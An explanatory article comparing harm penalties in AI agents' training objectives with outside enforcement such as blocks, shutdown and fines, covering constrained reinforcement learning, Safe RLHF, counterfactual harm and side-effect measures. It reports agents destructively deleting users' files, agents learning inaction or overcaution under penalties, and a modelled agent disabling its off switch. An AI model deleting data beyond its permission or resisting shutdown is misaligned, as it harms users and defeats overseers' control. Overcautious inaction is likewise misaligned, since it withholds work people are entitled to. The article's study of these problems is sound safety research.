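# Preventing harm by AI agents: penalties in the objective compared with outside sanctions

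## Putting harm in the objective and enforcing from outside: what the two mean

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or placing orders. Some of the actions it could take may harm people who have no part in the task. There are two broad ways to prevent this. Designers can make harm count against the agent in the objective they train it on, so that training steers it towards harmless ways of working. Or someone other than the agent, whether its operator, a platform or a public authority, can block its harmful actions, shut it down or punish it. Writers often call the first method "internalizing" harm, but "internalizing" has at least three meanings.

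### Policy, reward, training and deployment

Both methods build on the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, say a list of the files on a disk, and picks an action. The rule that leads from observation to action is its policy. In a modern agent the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After the action the world changes, and the training software issues a reward, a number that scores what happened. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, a paper on taxing learning agents, give the usual formal version. The policy π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a on observation o, and the agent's objective is the expected total of its rewards,

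E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

During training, software adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. After deployment, the weights normally stay fixed and nobody needs to compute a reward. The deployed agent follows a policy that reward shaped earlier, and does not collect reward the way a worker collects wages.

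A harm term is the part of the objective that lowers the agent's score for harm. In its simplest form it turns each reward r into r − λĥ. Here ĥ is the harm estimate, the number that a designer, a model or an overseer assigns to the harm of an action, and λ is the harm weight, which sets how heavily that estimate counts against the task. The true harm h appears nowhere in the formula. (Designers can also set a limit on total harm, called a constraint, and search for the best policy that stays within it.)

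Outside enforcement is any response to harm by something other than the agent's own objective. Blocking stops an action before it takes effect, often with a safety filter that checks each proposed action. Shutdown stops the agent itself. A sanction imposes a penalty after someone has detected a violation. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, write that sanctions are meant to make the expected payoff from misconduct lower than the payoff from compliance. The sanctions they list for AI agents include fines, loss of access to tools or communication channels, a lower reputation score, and temporary or permanent exclusion from a platform.

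### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a shared computer. The fast route is to delete whatever is large. This earns the agent a task reward of 10 but destroys other people's files, a true harm of 15. The careful route is to check who owns each file and delete only junk. This takes longer and earns a reward of 7, but harms nobody. If we count everyone's interests, the fast route is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the careful route is worth 7. An agent trained on task reward alone still learns the fast route, because 10 is more than 7 and the task reward leaves out the harm to other people.

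The request also doesn't forbid the deletions, and an agent may take that as permission. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the model could assume actions are allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited them.

With a penalty for harm added, the fast route scores 10 − λĥ, where λ is the harm weight and ĥ is the estimated harm. The careful route still scores 7, so the agent switches to it once λĥ exceeds 3. If the agent correctly estimates the harm at 15, the two routes tie at a harm weight of 0.2, and the agent takes the careful route at any higher weight. At a weight of 1, for example, the fast route scores −5.

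The threshold of 3 is the advantage of the fast route and doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. A penalty of 4 therefore works as well here as a penalty of 15, but only by luck. If the fast route were worth 18, its advantage would be 11, so a penalty of 4 would fail where a penalty of 15 would succeed. If it were worth 30, even the accurate penalty of 15 wouldn't prevent the deletions, since 30 − 15 is still more than 7. An agent with enough to gain will cause the harm despite a penalty of this kind.

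A block removes the fast route, whatever that route is worth, so the agent must take the careful one or look for another way to delete. A shutdown ends the run early, so an overseer who sees files disappearing can save the ones that remain, but it does not restore the rest. The prospect of a shutdown affects the agent's choice only if its policy takes that prospect into account. A fine leaves both routes open and comes afterwards. It changes the route if the fine the agent expects, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, is more than 3.

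Agents have caused this kind of damage in practice. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to clear up junk left by other agents. The script deleted 700 GB that turned out to be Guillemot's own data folder and a week's work. A month earlier, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, an OpenAI agent on a cleanup task deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory before Shumer stopped the process. This was a shutdown in the sense used here, but it came late. Both agents made errors rather than choosing a fast, harmful route over a careful one. In Shumer's case, a sub-agent put the wrong folder name in a delete command. The disk-space example leaves out such mistakes to isolate the trade-off.

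### Three meanings of "internalize"

The oldest of the three meanings comes from economics. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which counts the effects on everybody. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps or harms third parties, who neither pay for the benefit nor receive compensation for the harm. One of Pigou's examples is factory smoke, which inflicts a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" in damaged buildings, extra washing and extra artificial light. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities whose private product is too large relative to their social product and pay bounties to those where it is too small. Economists now call these effects on third parties externalities and say that a tax equal to the harm internalizes it. In the disk-space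 example, that tax is 15 per run of the fast route. Pigou held that where the relations among the people affected are very complex, as in the building of a town, taxes and bounties may not be enough, and an authority may also have to control individuals' actions directly.

Hua and colleagues apply Pigou's idea to groups of learning agents. They define an externality as an effect of an agent's actions on others that its own reward leaves out. They measure it as the drop in the group's total long-run reward when that agent departs from the jointly best plan while all the others keep to it. Computing this drop directly requires knowing the best plan, so they train an extra program, the tax planner, to approximate the drop. The planner observes the state of the game and everyone's actions, sets a tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent, and learns to maximize the sum of all rewards. Each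 agent trains on its own reward, minus its tax, plus its share of the pooled taxes.

The learned tax was tested in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can go through a door and collect 10. Agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely, since neither gains by pulling the lever. The learned tax took points from the agent that went through the door and gave points to the agent at the lever, and the group settled on the best outcome, which takes a single step and earns a total of 9. In Cleanup, a harder game, apples grow only if an agent clears waste, which earns nothing. Among five agents trained with the tax, one became a full-time cleaner supported by allowances, while the full-time apple pickers were taxed heavily. These games are small, and the planner sees everything in them, which no real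 authority does, but they show that Pigou's scheme can work when the taxpayers are learning programs.

Psychologists use "internalization" differently. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as "the process of taking in a value or regulation". A student who does homework only for fear of punishment at home has done little of this, much less than one who believes the work matters for a chosen career. Ryan and Deci place people who act to avoid guilt or anxiety between these two students. The pressure on such people comes from within, but they have not fully accepted the rule as their own.

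Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, similarly distinguishes internalization from compliance, which means going along to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. He reports an experiment, first published in 1958, that separated the two. Black college freshmen heard one of several taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Some heard a speaker presented as having power over rewards and punishments, others a speaker presented as credible. On the questionnaires that followed, students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the changed opinion only when that speaker would be able to see their answers, while those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it whether or not anyone was watching.

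The third meaning belongs to machine learning, where a model has internalized a behaviour once training has written a disposition towards it into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example involving the same harm as the disk-space case. It reports that the company's earlier coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This reward is a bounty, but a penalty could also have worked. When an agent has only two routes to choose from, a bounty of more than 3 for the careful route changes its choice just as a penalty of more than 3 on the fast one does.

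An actor can bear the full cost of a harm without having internalized anything in the other two senses. Suppose an agent's weights no longer change, and the platform it works on charges its account 15 for every run of the fast route. If the agent knows about the charge and takes it into account when planning, it chooses the careful route, which is the result Pigou wanted. Yet its weights are the same, it has adopted no new value, and once the charge lapses the fast route is again worth 10 to the careful route's 7. Pigou described much the same pattern among tenant farmers, who bear the cost of exhausted soil only while their lease lasts. Near the end of a lease, they often took so much out of the land that yields stayed low for years.

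Conversely, a deployed agent that learned the careful route from a harm term no longer loses reward for causing harm, because nobody is computing its reward. Any restraint it shows comes from its weights. Only experiments can settle whether that restraint is anything like a value or a narrow habit tied to the situations it met in training.

### Cases that blur the line

The names of these measures do not reliably show how they work. Idowu and colleagues classify reward penalties as sanctions, and the case they report shows why this is confusing. Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated competing platforms whose pricing programs learned, without being instructed to, to keep prices high together. The researchers then added a penalty to the learning update whenever a platform's price rose above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. Someone outside the agent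 set that penalty in response to misconduct, much as a regulator sets a fine, but it entered the quantity the program was learning to increase. If a fine of 15 enters the training signal each time the agent deletes other people's files, the result is 10 − 15, the same as with a harm term of λĥ = 15, so both have the same effect on learning.

If the agent only reads about the fine, in its instructions or in a platform's terms of use, its policy is the same function as before with new information in its input. The fine affects what the agent does by changing what it predicts will happen if it deletes the files, so an agent that never saw the notice, or that expects not to be caught, has no reason to change route.

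A penalty can also act at the moment of choice. A program might subtract a harm estimate from the score of each candidate action and pass on the best one. In the example, it would compare 10 − 15 with 7 and pick the careful route. The formula is the same as for the harm term, but the policy that proposed the actions is unchanged and would choose as before if the scoring program were removed. Rejecting a language model's output and making it try again, which Idowu and colleagues list among the penalties for such agents, also leaves the model's weights unchanged, as does changing the prompt. OpenAI combined the training described above with extra prompting, which told the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user, and with a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default keeps the agent from editing files outside the current project. Of these three measures against the same harm, only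 the training altered the weights.

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as finding that the deletions of July 2026 were most common where users had given the agent full access and turned off both sandboxing and automatic review. Techzine reported that OpenAI's first announced remedies were a revised developer message, a push towards safer permission settings and additional safeguards. The first two can change what an agent does without changing its policy.

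We can sort most of these cases by asking whether the change in behaviour would persist if only the agent's weights were copied to another computer. It would persist if it came from training on a harm term, no matter who set the penalty, but not if it came from a filter, a prompt, an overseer or the threat of a fine. Some cases are mixed, because a block that operates during training can teach the policy that the blocked action earns nothing, and part of the block's effect is then copied with the weights.

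| Measure | Who estimates the harm | When the cost or block applies | Does it change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm term | Designers, or a model they built | During training | Yes |
| Fine added to the training reward | Whoever sets the fine | During training | Yes |
| Fine the agent reads about | Whoever sets the fine | After detection, though the forecast acts earlier | No |
| Penalty when actions are selected | Designers of the scoring program | Before each action | No |
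| Block | Designers of the filter | At the attempt | Only if it also operates in training |
| Shutdown | The overseer | Once someone notices harm | Only if it also operates in training |

The table's other columns matter more than the labels in the first. The agent's behaviour will reflect the mistakes of whoever estimates the harm. A measure's timing determines whether it can prevent the damage or only respond to it, and only a change to the agent's policy stays with the agent wherever it goes.

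Comparing the two methods then means answering three questions. Does the change in behaviour last, even in situations unlike those where the agent learned it? What happens under each method when the harm estimate is wrong, for instance when deleting the files counts as 2 although the true harm is 15? And what does the agent do once someone removes the harm term from its objective, or the enforcer from its surroundings?

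## Penalties and limits on harm that can be measured

The easiest harms to put into an objective are those a program can count, such as files deleted without permission or phone calls placed outside business hours. Designers can penalize the agent for each unit of harm or cap the total.

### A price or a limit

Write R(π) for the total task reward that a policy π earns on average, and H(π) for the total estimated harm it causes on average. The penalized objective is

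maximize R(π) − λH(π),

with a harm weight λ that the designers fix in advance. The constrained objective is

maximize R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d,

where d is the most harm they will accept. A fixed λ sets a price. The designers say what a unit of harm costs and find out afterwards how much of it the agent causes. A constraint sets a quantity, and the price follows from it.

Researchers usually state the second problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models an agent's surroundings so that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. The constrained version, as described in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), keeps a separate total for each kind of cost and requires each expected total to stay under its own limit.

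In the disk-space example, the fast route earned 10 and did harm of 15, while the careful route earned 7 and did none. If the agent takes the fast route in a share p of its runs, its average reward is 7 + 3p and its average harm is 15p. Under a limit of 1.5 on average harm per run, the best policy takes the fast route in one run out of ten and earns an average of 7.3. No fixed penalty λ per unit of harm singles out that policy. The penalized score is 7 + (3 − 15λ)p, so the agent always takes the fast route if λ is below 0.2 and never takes it if λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every mixture scores the same.

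This gap between penalties and limits is common in neural networks, according to Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none met the target exactly. The smaller weights left the requirement unmet, and the larger ones overshot it and reduced accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training used the same 20 values as step sizes. It hit the target with 15 of them and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, but each extra try requires a full training run.

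### How training finds the price

The adjusting method works with a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(H(π) − d).

The constrained problem is equivalent to choosing a policy to maximize L when an opponent responds by choosing λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, H(π) − d is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays under the limit, raising λ would only increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals the task reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most task reward within the limit.

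In practice the training software alternates between the two players. It first holds λ still and improves the policy on R(π) − λH(π), since the leftover term λd is the same for every policy. Then it measures the harm and moves λ in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. Harm above d raises λ, and harm below d lowers it until it reaches zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

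Suppose the limit is again 1.5, η is 0.01, λ starts at zero and the policy adapts fully before each update. At first the agent takes the fast route every time, so harm is 15 and λ rises by 0.135 per update. After two updates λ is 0.27, above the threshold of 0.2, and the agent switches to the careful route. Harm drops to zero, and λ falls by 0.015 per update until it reaches 0.195, when the agent returns to the fast route. From then on, one round of fast runs alternates with nine rounds of careful ones. Harm averages exactly 1.5 over time, but the agent never follows the one-in-ten mixture.

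Real policies change more gradually, but oscillation is a known weakness of the method. If λ reacts too slowly, the policy keeps violating the limit in the meantime. The usual remedies come from control engineering. In a small test problem that no fixed weight can solve, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, but only after they damped the updates to λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulated environments.

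Suppose the designers had set d at 20. Even an agent that always takes the fast route causes less harm than that, so the update lowers λ to zero, the harm term disappears from the objective, and the agent destroys files in every run. Unlike a fixed λ, which penalizes whatever harm remains, an adaptive λ reduces harm only to the limit.

A limit on average harm has another weakness when the harm is rare and severe. The policy that destroyed files in one run out of ten stayed within its limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that constrained Markov decision processes allow catastrophic violations if they are rare enough. They trained an agent on a simulated driving task with a cost budget, once with a limit on its average cost and once with a limit on the expected amount by which its cost exceeded the budget. The first version kept its average cost just under the budget, but single episodes often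 went over, sometimes to more than double the budget. The second version reduced the expected excess almost to zero and lost relatively little reward.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the adaptive λ to language models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's judgments of its responses. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which estimated harm. They first wrote the limit to require every response to be harmless, but relaxed it to a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version.

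After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. Each round used new training data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model, so the adaptive λ cannot account for all of the improvement. To test its effect more directly, they also trained with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the adaptive version still outperformed them in evaluations by GPT-4.

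Later work has kept the basic problem but changed most parts of the approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) avoids the memory and computation needed to train separate reward and cost models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost as the model generates its answer and does not change the weights, so a copy of the weights would not include its effect. As recently as August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used the objective of Dai and colleagues as the standard one.

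### Penalizing the path

Safe RLHF scores single responses in a conversation, but an agent takes many steps, and much of the harm it can do happens during those steps and doesn't show in the result. An agent that makes phone calls for a customer may get more done if it calls someone repeatedly or skips an identity check. If so, training that rewards only the outcome teaches it to do both. In July 2026, researchers published a training recipe that scores the outcome and the steps separately, with a penalty for each step that breaks a rule a program can check.

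The separation matters because of how such training assigns credit. The software usually runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes actions more likely when they come from attempts with a positive advantage. When every attempt fails, the outcome scores are all equal, so the policy does not change from these scores alone. The number of violations usually still differs between attempts. Suppose four failed attempts contain 3, 1, 0 and 2 violations, at a penalty of 1 each. The average path score is −1.5, so the clean attempt lies 1.5 above it and the worst one 1.5 below. The agent can therefore learn to follow the rules before it can do the task. The recipe computes this comparison separately from the outcome score and attaches the penalty to the action that broke the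 rule.

On a set of file-handling tasks, with rules such as not overwriting a file the agent had never read, training on outcomes alone gave the agent nothing to learn from in 65% of rounds. With the path score, that share was 8%. In a harder test, the researchers gave real software bugs to a model too weak to fix them. Its behaviour stayed flat throughout outcome training. With path scores, the model ran more tests and almost stopped repeating failed commands and making untested edits. The training recipe also gives credit for running tests, which partly explains the rise in testing but not the fall in penalized behaviour. The model still fixed essentially no bugs.

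The result closest to the disk-space case comes from TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Agents trained with the penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for agents trained on outcomes alone. Both groups had similar task success rates, close to zero. A penalty can therefore reduce violations by an agent that mostly fails, but a capable agent would be a harder test because it has more to gain from breaking the rules.

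The recipe pairs each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, and the credit works only if the agent sometimes tries that action. In one experiment, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. It never did so by chance, and every method based on reward alone failed completely. The agent began to learn after a single demonstration.

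Once compliance levels off, the recipe fades out the penalty and the credit, a step its designers describe as safe. On the file-handling tasks, leaving them in place made the agent overcautious and its episodes too long, while fading them out protected its final success rate. On mathematical proofs, where the path score was a credit for progress, the agent ended at 99% success with fading and 100% without it, a difference within noise. Both comparisons measured task success, so they show that removing the path score does not harm task performance, but they don't show whether violations stayed low afterwards, which is the measure needed to judge whether compliance persists.

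### Why a penalty alone teaches inaction

Suppose the designers of the disk-space agent dropped the task reward and kept only the penalty. The fast route would score −15, while the careful route and doing nothing would both score 0. Since even a careful agent sometimes misjudges a file, doing nothing would have the best expected score. The July recipe calls this the inaction trap.

They produced it on purpose in a theorem-proving task by penalizing the agent for every faulty proof step and giving no reward for a finished proof. In all three training runs, the agent's success fell to almost nothing, because it could avoid every penalty by attempting no steps. Adding a credit for useful steps, still with no reward for the finished proof, rescued one run out of three. A milder version appeared in a simulated airline service desk, where general rules such as confirming before a risky action had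 little to do with what customers needed. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to stop taking risky actions at all.

Restoring the task reward keeps the agent from preferring to do nothing only while the harm weight λ is moderate. Suppose the careful route has a 5% chance of destroying someone's files, an expected harm of 0.75. Its score is then 7 − 0.75λ, which falls below zero, the score for doing nothing, once λ passes about 9.3. A language model can similarly do nothing by refusing to answer, which Dai and colleagues note is safe but useless to the person asking.

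### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

So far the harm estimate has counted bad events, which can mislead when some of them would have happened anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a definition in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. The paper measures harm relative to a default action, such as giving a placebo, and subtracts this harm, weighted by λ, from the objective: V = U − λh, where U is how well off the person ends up and h is the harm.

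Their example shows how the definition differs from a count of deaths. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among those who would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Score with a penalty of λ per death | 80 − 20λ | 80 − 20λ |
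| Score with a penalty of λ per counterfactual harm | 80 | 80 − 10λ |

A penalty on deaths ranks the treatments equally at any weight. A penalty on counterfactual harm favours treatment 1 at any weight above zero, and Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer that treatment too. To use this second penalty, designers need a causal model of how the treatment works, because death rates alone don't show who would have lived without treatment.

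Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They define an action's harm rate as the share of patients in a given state who do worse under it than they would have done under a reference action. They subtract λ times this rate from the outcome at each step and train a policy on the adjusted outcomes. In their small example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms half the patients at each step. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate. Per patient, the switch lowers the outcome by 0.25 and the harm rate summed over both steps by 0.5, so it gives a better adjusted outcome when λ exceeds 0.5.

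Li and colleagues also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained on outcomes alone scored 6.06, with a harm rate of 26.8%. A harm weight of 3 lowered the score to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12.2%, and a weight of 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. They calculated these harm rates from the same kind of estimate that the training had penalized. The lower rates therefore show that the policy learned its objective, but it would harm fewer patients only if the estimate is right.

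Nobody can fully check that estimate against data, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without a treatment. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation, ρ, between the two outcomes. Suppose a treatment is better than the reference by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 1. Under their formula, the harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. They recommend trying several values. In the HIV test at a weight of 5, the harm rate ranged from 8.1% to 11.3% across those three values of ρ, still far below 26.8%.

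*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a harder case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm, yet the drone plainly harmed them. Beckers and colleagues instead ask whether the action actually caused an outcome worse than some default. Richens and colleagues reply that their own approach can handle such cases with a fuller causal analysis. Both approaches require someone to choose the default. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, the patient's family will compare the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital may compare it only with what its system could have achieved.

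### When the gain is large enough

Under any of these definitions, a penalty for harm does not stop an agent that has enough to gain, such as the disk-space agent when the fast route is worth 30. By Pigou's reasoning, the agent should take that route, because the extra gain exceeds the harm. But the people who lose their files do not receive the 30, and they may think nobody had the right to make that trade.

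Designers who share that view can use a limit. Setting d to zero rules out the fast route, however much it earns. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a requirement that is not negotiable should always take this form. Under a fixed penalty, a language model that must never give unsafe responses may end up giving a few in return for a little more helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off. Relaxing a limit is also easy to notice, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences and harms with no clear threshold, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data can still break it on new data.

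During training, the limit still works through a penalty weighted by λ. To rule out a fast route worth 30, λ must rise above about 1.53, where 15λ exceeds the route's advantage of 23. The software can raise λ this far only if the agent meets a route like this in training. If the largest gain it met there was 10, a much lower λ was enough to satisfy the limit, and the agent has not been trained to reject a gain of 30.

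Strict priority goes further than either. It ranks actions by harm first and uses reward only to break ties, so no gain can justify any harm. Richens and colleagues cite a medical version, "first, do no harm", which places a doctor's duty not to harm above the duty to help. In their example, the rule rejects treatment 2 but allows treatment 1, which harms nobody and saves more people than no treatment. In practice, the reference action has a harm rate of zero by definition and almost any alternative will leave some patient worse off, so strict priority would nearly always require doctors to choose the reference. If the reference is to do nothing, the rule leads back to the inaction trap. A small limit above zero avoids this, but the designers must then decide how much harm to allow. Whether a limit or a penalty is safer depends partly on how unsure they are of the harm.

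## Penalizing side effects nobody listed

Every penalty and limit described so far requires someone to name the harm first. The disk-space agent can lose points for deleting other people's files because its designers thought of that, but they may not have thought that it would stop a colleague's overnight computation to release temporary files, or loosen the permissions on a folder to look inside. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) treats this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. Designers can usually say what they want done, but each action has many effects, and nobody can write a penalty for every bad one.

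An impact measure replaces the list with one quantity, how much the agent changes the world, and subtracts it from the task reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, suggests building in the assumption that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. People have already arranged their homes, offices and disks to suit themselves, so a large change nobody asked for will probably make things worse. On this view, an agent that changes little will do little harm, including harm nobody foresaw.

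### A baseline and a deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts. The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, such as the state in which the agent found things. The deviation measure d says how far the actual state s is from the baseline s′. At each step the agent receives

r − λ · d(s; s′),

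where r is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula has the same shape as the harm term, but d does not refer to any particular harm.

The agent still has to make the changes its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent crossing a room, where a vase stands on the shortest path, with an agent making an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible. Walking into the vase would save the first agent only a little time, so a moderate penalty makes it go around. The second agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the same penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out making the omelette, however large the reward.

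### Relative reachability, worked by hand

A simple deviation measure asks whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred then count the same, since either puts the baseline out of reach for good. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability looks at every possible state instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

Here N is the number of states, and reach(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a deterministic world, it equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. With the discount factor γ set to 1, it is 1 for states the agent can still reach and 0 for the rest. Because of the "max", the penalty counts only losses of reachability.

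In a simple example, an agent stands on the left or right side of a room and a vase is intact or broken, which gives four states. The agent starts on the left with the vase intact. Crossing in a straight line earns 10 but knocks the vase over, while walking around it earns 9. The agent can break the vase at any time, but nobody can mend it. Here γ is 1 and the baseline is the state in which the agent stays put.

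| Can the agent still reach this state? | Baseline | After walking around | After the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation d | 0 | 0 | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 |

The straight path, which breaks the vase, scores 10 − 0.5λ, where λ is the weight on the side-effect penalty. The detour scores 9, so the agent walks around the vase once λ exceeds 2, without having been told that vases matter. At λ = 4, the penalty for an irreversible loss of this size is 2, which protects the vase but would not stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette worth 10.

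With a second vase, there are eight states in all. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both puts six out of reach, a deviation of 0.75. In general, breaking k vases gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The penalty rises with the damage, but each additional vase adds less, so an agent that has broken a few has little reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback, though this would bring back some of the work of specifying what matters.

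### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of that kind the agent could collect from state s if it began with action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

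R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The upper sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The lower sum puts that change on a common scale.

Random goals can be useful here because goals overlap. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs something the machine could have made. If the agent stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it probably also stays able to pursue the one its designers meant but failed to write down. The designers can then correct the objective before anything irreversible happens. In one small test world, five random reward functions were enough.

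The absolute value bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables its off switch. It can't pursue any goal while it is off, so disabling the switch raises its prospects on nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

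### What to compare the agent with

The obvious baseline is the starting state. It works when the agent is the only thing that changes the world, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for what other people do. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by preventing the meal. With this baseline, agents using either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, a failure researchers call interference. They scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

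The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another example, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents trained with this baseline lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. Whether this happens depends on how deviation is measured. The version worked through above ignores travel time and counts only losses. An agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one, so this version does not penalize keeping it intact, and it passed this test.

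The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent receives at most one penalty for rescuing the vase. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would count as a new change.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. When it does fall, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The error can be large, as an off-switch example in *Conservative Agency* shows. The only auxiliary goal in the example is to stay on. At the discount factor of 0.996 used in the paper's experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 before scaling, because the agent then runs indefinitely instead of being shut off. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, since an agent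 that waited could still disable the switch at the next step.

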